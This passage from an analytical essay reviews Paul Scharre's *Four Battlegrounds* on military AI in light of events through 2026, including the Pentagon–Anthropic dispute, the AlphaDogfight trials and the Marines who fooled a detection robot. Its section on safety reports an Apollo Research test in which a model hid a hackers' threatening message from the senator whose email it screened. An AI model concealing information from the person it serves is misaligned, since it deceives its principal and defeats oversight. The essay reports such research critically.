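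He blamed the Pentagon for much of the trouble, because it said almost nothing about what Maven did. Officials also often used the word "lethality", and one applied it to a cloud computing project. Scharre said the protesters were wrong to think the military was using AI to kill people, because Maven only helped analysts make sense of images. That defence is much weaker now. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books of *Project Maven*, Katrina Manson's history of the programme, Maven has technology "to identify targets at speed and scale" and its systems are in every branch of the armed forces.

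By 2023 Scharre believed relations between the military and the technology companies had largely recovered. All the big companies, including Google, were working with the military, and start-ups were eager to join them. He thought red tape was now a bigger obstacle than protest.

### The dispute with Anthropic

For two years events supported Scharre. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December it announced GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

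The companies' terms then became a problem, because Anthropic prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

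On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In August a federal district judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued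 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. GenAI.mil added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

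In addition to the limits set by contracts, developers train their models to decline some requests. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

Scharre was right that the companies would come back, and Google's return is the clearest case. But relations between the companies and the military have not fully recovered. In 2018 employees forced a company to withdraw from military work, while in 2026 the government expelled a company that wanted to continue under two restrictions. The military can manage without that company as long as other leading developers accept its terms, but it has given up the models of a company near the top of the December 2026 ranking. The dispute also weakens Scharre's contrast with China, where he said employees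 who wrote such a letter would go to jail. An American company can still refuse the government and take it to court, but it may lose more than the contract.

Red tape has outlasted the dispute over Maven, as Scharre expected. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build AI agents or connect the model to an email inbox. Britain's admirals had a similar problem, because the country had good aircraft but another service controlled them.

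## War and AI safety, from the claims of 2023 to 2026

Scharre complained about red tape because he expected AI to change how armed forces fight, and he wanted the Pentagon to work out how before its rivals did. *Four Battlegrounds* opens with a simulated dogfight in which a program beat an experienced fighter pilot. It also describes a test in which eight Marines, one of them disguised as a tree, got past a robot trained to detect people.

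### The dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to persuade fighter pilots that a program could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams spent less than a year training programs to fly a simulated F-16. In August 2020 the programs fought one another over three days, and the one from Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final. Heron's program then flew against an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who used a virtual reality simulator.

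Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that the program won "fifteen to zero", and he repeated the score in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), an article adapted from the book. But DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, both give the score as 5–0. Scharre didn't explain the higher figure in either place, so 5–0 is the one to use.

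The program relied partly on forward-quarter gunshots, which a pilot fires while two aircraft are flying straight at each other. The aircraft close at hundreds of miles an hour, so the pilot has only a split second to hit the target. Training rules ban pilots from taking the shot because the aircraft might collide. One fighter pilot called such shots "almost impossible" for humans. Heron's engineers had not programmed the tactic. The program learned it during its own training, in which collisions harmed nobody.

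This makes the result harder to interpret. Some of the program's advantage came from better aim, which Fortune (2020) reported as one of its strengths, and some came from its freedom to do things human pilots are not allowed to practise. Scharre's answer was that "War isn't fair", and an air force might well accept the risk of a collision when no pilot is on board, though it could still lose the aircraft.

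Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Chinese military researchers have since reported that their program beat a human in a dogfight between two small real aircraft, though the human controlled theirs from the ground, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*.

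Scharre saw the same pattern in the computer strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Both sides have the same information and their units have the same speed and abilities, so a program can win only by processing information and giving orders better. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs coordinated their attacks better than human teams, even with a 200-millisecond delay meant to match human reactions. Scharre concluded that AI might be especially valuable in command and control, the work of directing forces. He wanted the Pentagon to spend more on experiments and wargames, because armed forces would have to discover tactics that no person would think of.

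### The Marines' test

The robot came from a DARPA programme called Squad X, which aimed to warn a squad when people were approaching in complex urban areas. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the book's account. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the robot so its software could learn what a walking person looks like. On the seventh day, the engineers parked it in the middle of an intersection. The Marines had to start 300 metres away, reach the robot undetected and touch it.

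All eight Marines reached the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted the whole way. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA recalled hearing them giggle. Another stripped a fir tree and walked up to the robot behind its branches.

Scharre calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system works well in the conditions it was trained on and fails when they change. The technical term for the change is distributional shift. The software had learned the shape and movement of someone walking, which was not enough to recognize a person doing somersaults. A human guard would have found a moving box suspicious even without having seen anyone approach under one before.

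The same explanation covers the dogfight, in which Heron's program met its human opponent in the kind of simulated combat it had trained for. The Marines, however, had good reason to do something the robot had never seen, as does an enemy in a real war. A high score in a fixed setting is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in combat.

The Dota 2 programs played well but adapted poorly to change. They won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games. But whenever the game's developer added characters or changed the map, OpenAI's researchers had to rework the model by hand, a process they called "surgery". In one match the audience chose a poor team of characters for the programs, which kept using their usual tactics and played badly.

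The Marines' story is still an anecdote. The published accounts don't give the robot's success rate against people who simply walked, and six days of film of a few Marines is very little training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on millions of varied images might well notice the box, but it would have other gaps, and an enemy would look for them. Levenson (2024), in *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the coverage of such failures one of the book's strengths. He compared AI defences to a "digital Maginot line", sensible in design but limited by narrow training, and expected drug cartels and insurgents to find cheap ways around them.

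### Why safety is harder than capability

In his launch-day interview with Berg for Politico, Scharre said, "Making AI systems safe is in many ways harder than making them capable." The Marines' test suggests why. Engineers can show that a system is capable by having it do its task, but to show that it is safe they have to rule out failures in situations they haven't thought of.

Scharre cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the leading companies did not know how to do this. The chatbot had recently argued with users and declared its love for some of them. Microsoft responded by cutting conversations off after a few replies, which Scharre called a "band aid". He was worried because some of the best AI scientists could not make the chatbot stop behaving this way.

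He then applied the argument to rival countries. The United States had published rules for AI weapons, but China was less open about its own. A country that spent too little on safety risked accidents or unintended escalation. His example was the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States that month. American officials had come to think that wind might initially have blown it off course. The balloon shows how the problem arises, though it is not evidence about AI. One government loses control of an uncrewed craft, and the other has to guess whether the flight was deliberate.

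In late 2025 Scharre qualified this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. He said he knew of no clear example of an accidental war, and he did not expect a collision between drones to start a war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. He worried that accidents would make a crisis harder to control. He thought China's armed forces might take more risks because they felt behind, or because Xi had ordered them to deploy something. But the Chinese officers he had spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it.

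The United States neglects safety too. Lawfare quotes Hegseth telling the Pentagon that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. Scharre (2026) agreed that the Pentagon had to move faster, writing on 4 March 2026, the day after Hegseth labelled Claude a supply chain risk. But he blamed the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and called it a fallacy to blame ethics policies. He added that the Pentagon would have to catch up on checking that AI is reliable.

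That position is coherent, because the compliance paperwork that drove a radar start-up to sell itself is different from testing whether its software works. But testing also takes time, and a department that rewards speed will be tempted to cut testing along with the paperwork.

Scharre's claim about the companies has held up, although the failures have changed. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, he described an experiment by Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models. The researchers told a model that it was screening a US senator's email, then sent it a message from supposed hackers who threatened to publish the senator's emails if the senator heard about the break-in. With the right prompting, the model complied and hid the message, reasoning that this would protect the senator. By 2026, in an article excerpted by the speakers' bureau WWSG, Scharre listed hacking,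 manipulation, and lying and scheming against users among the risks of military AI.

### The dispute over the race

Two reviewers objected more to the contest Scharre described than to his account of the technology. In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review for the Journal of Democracy, Siddarth (2023) noted that he avoids the term "arms race" but still describes a race to lead in AI and write the rules of the next century. She thought avoiding the term changed little. Arms races tie innovation to the needs of the competition, and governance rarely advances alongside them.

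Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, supported Scharre's proposals on immigration and faster innovation. She mainly objected that he calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance" without supplying one. A few companies control the most advanced models, workers may lose their jobs, and citizens have almost no say in how institutions use AI. Scharre argues that American and European policy is legitimate because voters choose their governments. Siddarth thought that was not enough and suggested an international body to track AI's effects, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

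Scharre has often answered the charge that he promotes an arms race, starting before the book with CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the academic definition of an arms race, in which two countries push each other's defence spending above normal levels. The best outside estimate he knew of was that AI made up about 1 percent of the American military budget. "That's not even a priority," he told 80,000 Hours. He instead described a competition to adopt a technology both sides already have.

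Low military spending is evidence against an arms race in the strict sense, but it does not answer Siddarth, because a government can spend little on AI weapons and still put off safety rules for fear of China. Some American politicians have argued for doing that. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with rules. Nothing suggests that they got the idea from Scharre, who told Insider (2023) that nobody should take democracy for granted "at home or abroad". Even so, Siddarth was right that talk of a race makes caution look like losing.

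A reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, went much further and thought that Scharre seemed "mostly focused on convincing the US to go to war with China". The reviewer's reason was that about a quarter of the book describes Chinese repression and has little to do with how AI will change war. The book's part on repression has five of its 35 chapters, and adding the four on disinformation would bring the share to about a quarter.

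The book's policies and Scharre's public remarks do not seem to make a case for war. The reviewer quotes no passage that calls for it, and concedes that Scharre denies there is an arms race. The policies in the book are export controls, skilled immigration, better purchasing and joint rules among democracies. Scharre has also taken part in unofficial talks with experts from rival countries. He told the Carnegie Council that the United States had once shared permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with its competitors, and he hoped that governments would share AI safety technology in the same way. He also found other nuclear parallels useful, such as controlling a technology through its scarce physical inputs. The host of the episode, Anja Kaspersen, cautioned against analogies with deterrence.

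The same reviewer made a better point about safety. The book tells readers they "needn't fear robots rising up", at least not soon, and the reviewer asked when it would be time to worry about machines smarter than people. Scharre has since moved towards the reviewer's view. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that human-level AI could transform society within decades, and that developments he would once have expected by 2040 were already happening. He was now more scared of people misusing AI to design biological weapons than of autonomous weapons.

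### AI in recent wars

Scharre estimated that the war in Ukraine had put tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but people flew most of them by remote control, with one operator per drone. Jamming breaks the radio link between operator and drone, which gives both armies a reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. Levenson cites media reports from early 2024 that Ukraine had successfully used AI-enabled drones against Russian targets. Still, the war has mostly been a test of cheap drones, and only to a small extent of AI.

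Drones make it very difficult to gather troops for an attack unseen, so they seem to have helped keep the front lines still, an effect few people would have predicted from the dogfight. At sea they favoured the weaker side. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

The magazine +972 reported that Israel was using AI in its campaign in Gaza, which Israel denied. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that, whether or not the report was true, armed forces might not keep to the limits they set in peacetime. After the First World War, for example, many people condemned unrestricted submarine warfare, but the United States adopted it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

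In June 2026 Scharre (2026) called the conflict with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare". He said cheap drones and AI were letting smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest, and he no longer expected the United States to lead in these technologies as it once had in stealth. In 2023 he had called military AI a level playing field, but he was mainly comparing the United States with China. If Iran can compete in military AI too, export controls on advanced chips offer little protection from it. Scharre had told the Carnegie Council that 99 percent of AI applications do not need such chips.

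He expects much larger changes later. Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre compares it to the stock market, where trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes". Exchanges can halt trading automatically, but nobody can halt a "flash war" that way. Competition pushes armed forces toward faster, more automated combat even if they distrust the machines. Bob Work, who introduced the book's launch, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

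Scharre put this 30 or 40 years away. He expected small swarms of cooperating drones in 15 to 20 years and much faster change in cyberwarfare. Missiles and troops still need time to travel, and armed forces are slow to reorganise. These dates deserve little weight, since AI has repeatedly advanced faster than he expected. In the book he compares the present to 1913, when armed forces used aeroplanes mostly for reconnaissance and nobody could foresee the bomber fleets of the Second World War.

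### Rules for weapons and talks with China

In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which Scharre had helped draft, and it revised the policy in January 2023, a month before the launch. Both versions require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The revision added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviews. Official policy does not require humans to stay "in the loop", as Scharre pointed out to 80,000 Hours, though many American officers say they must.

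Scharre considers a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, because no major military power supports one. He would rather explore a ban on those that target people. He argued that soldiers can climb out of a tank that a machine is attacking, but they "can't stop being a person". People also move slowly enough for a human operator to approve each strike, whereas an attack on air defences under heavy jamming may leave no time for approval. The war in Ukraine weakens this last argument, because jamming there gives armies a reason to automate attacks on individual soldiers too.

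Scharre wants a firm rule that humans make the decisions about nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might have reasoned as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that it might, but said nobody could know how reliably, because there is no data on real surprise attacks for training or testing it. He preferred to have AI argue that an alarm is false and leave the judgement to people.

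Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

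If Bessent's account is right, the promise is much wider and vaguer than the nuclear one. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or giving a single order to release a thousand drones. The promise would also be hard to check. Scharre noted that inspectors can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures that no country will show its rivals. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term. It resembles Scharre's idea for an "autonomous incidents agreement", based on the Cold War deal that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. His version would also set rules for how drones behave before anything goes wrong.

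AI companies have also begun asking for limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

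Scharre had asked for independent testing in 2024, when he told the Carnegie Council that the public had to take the companies' word that their models were safe. The calls for a slowdown also support what he told Politico, since companies that knew how to make their systems safe would have less reason to ask for time. The companies may also have commercial reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are meant to restrain. That possibility is a reason to examine the details, but commercial motives would not explain why so many employees signed the letter.
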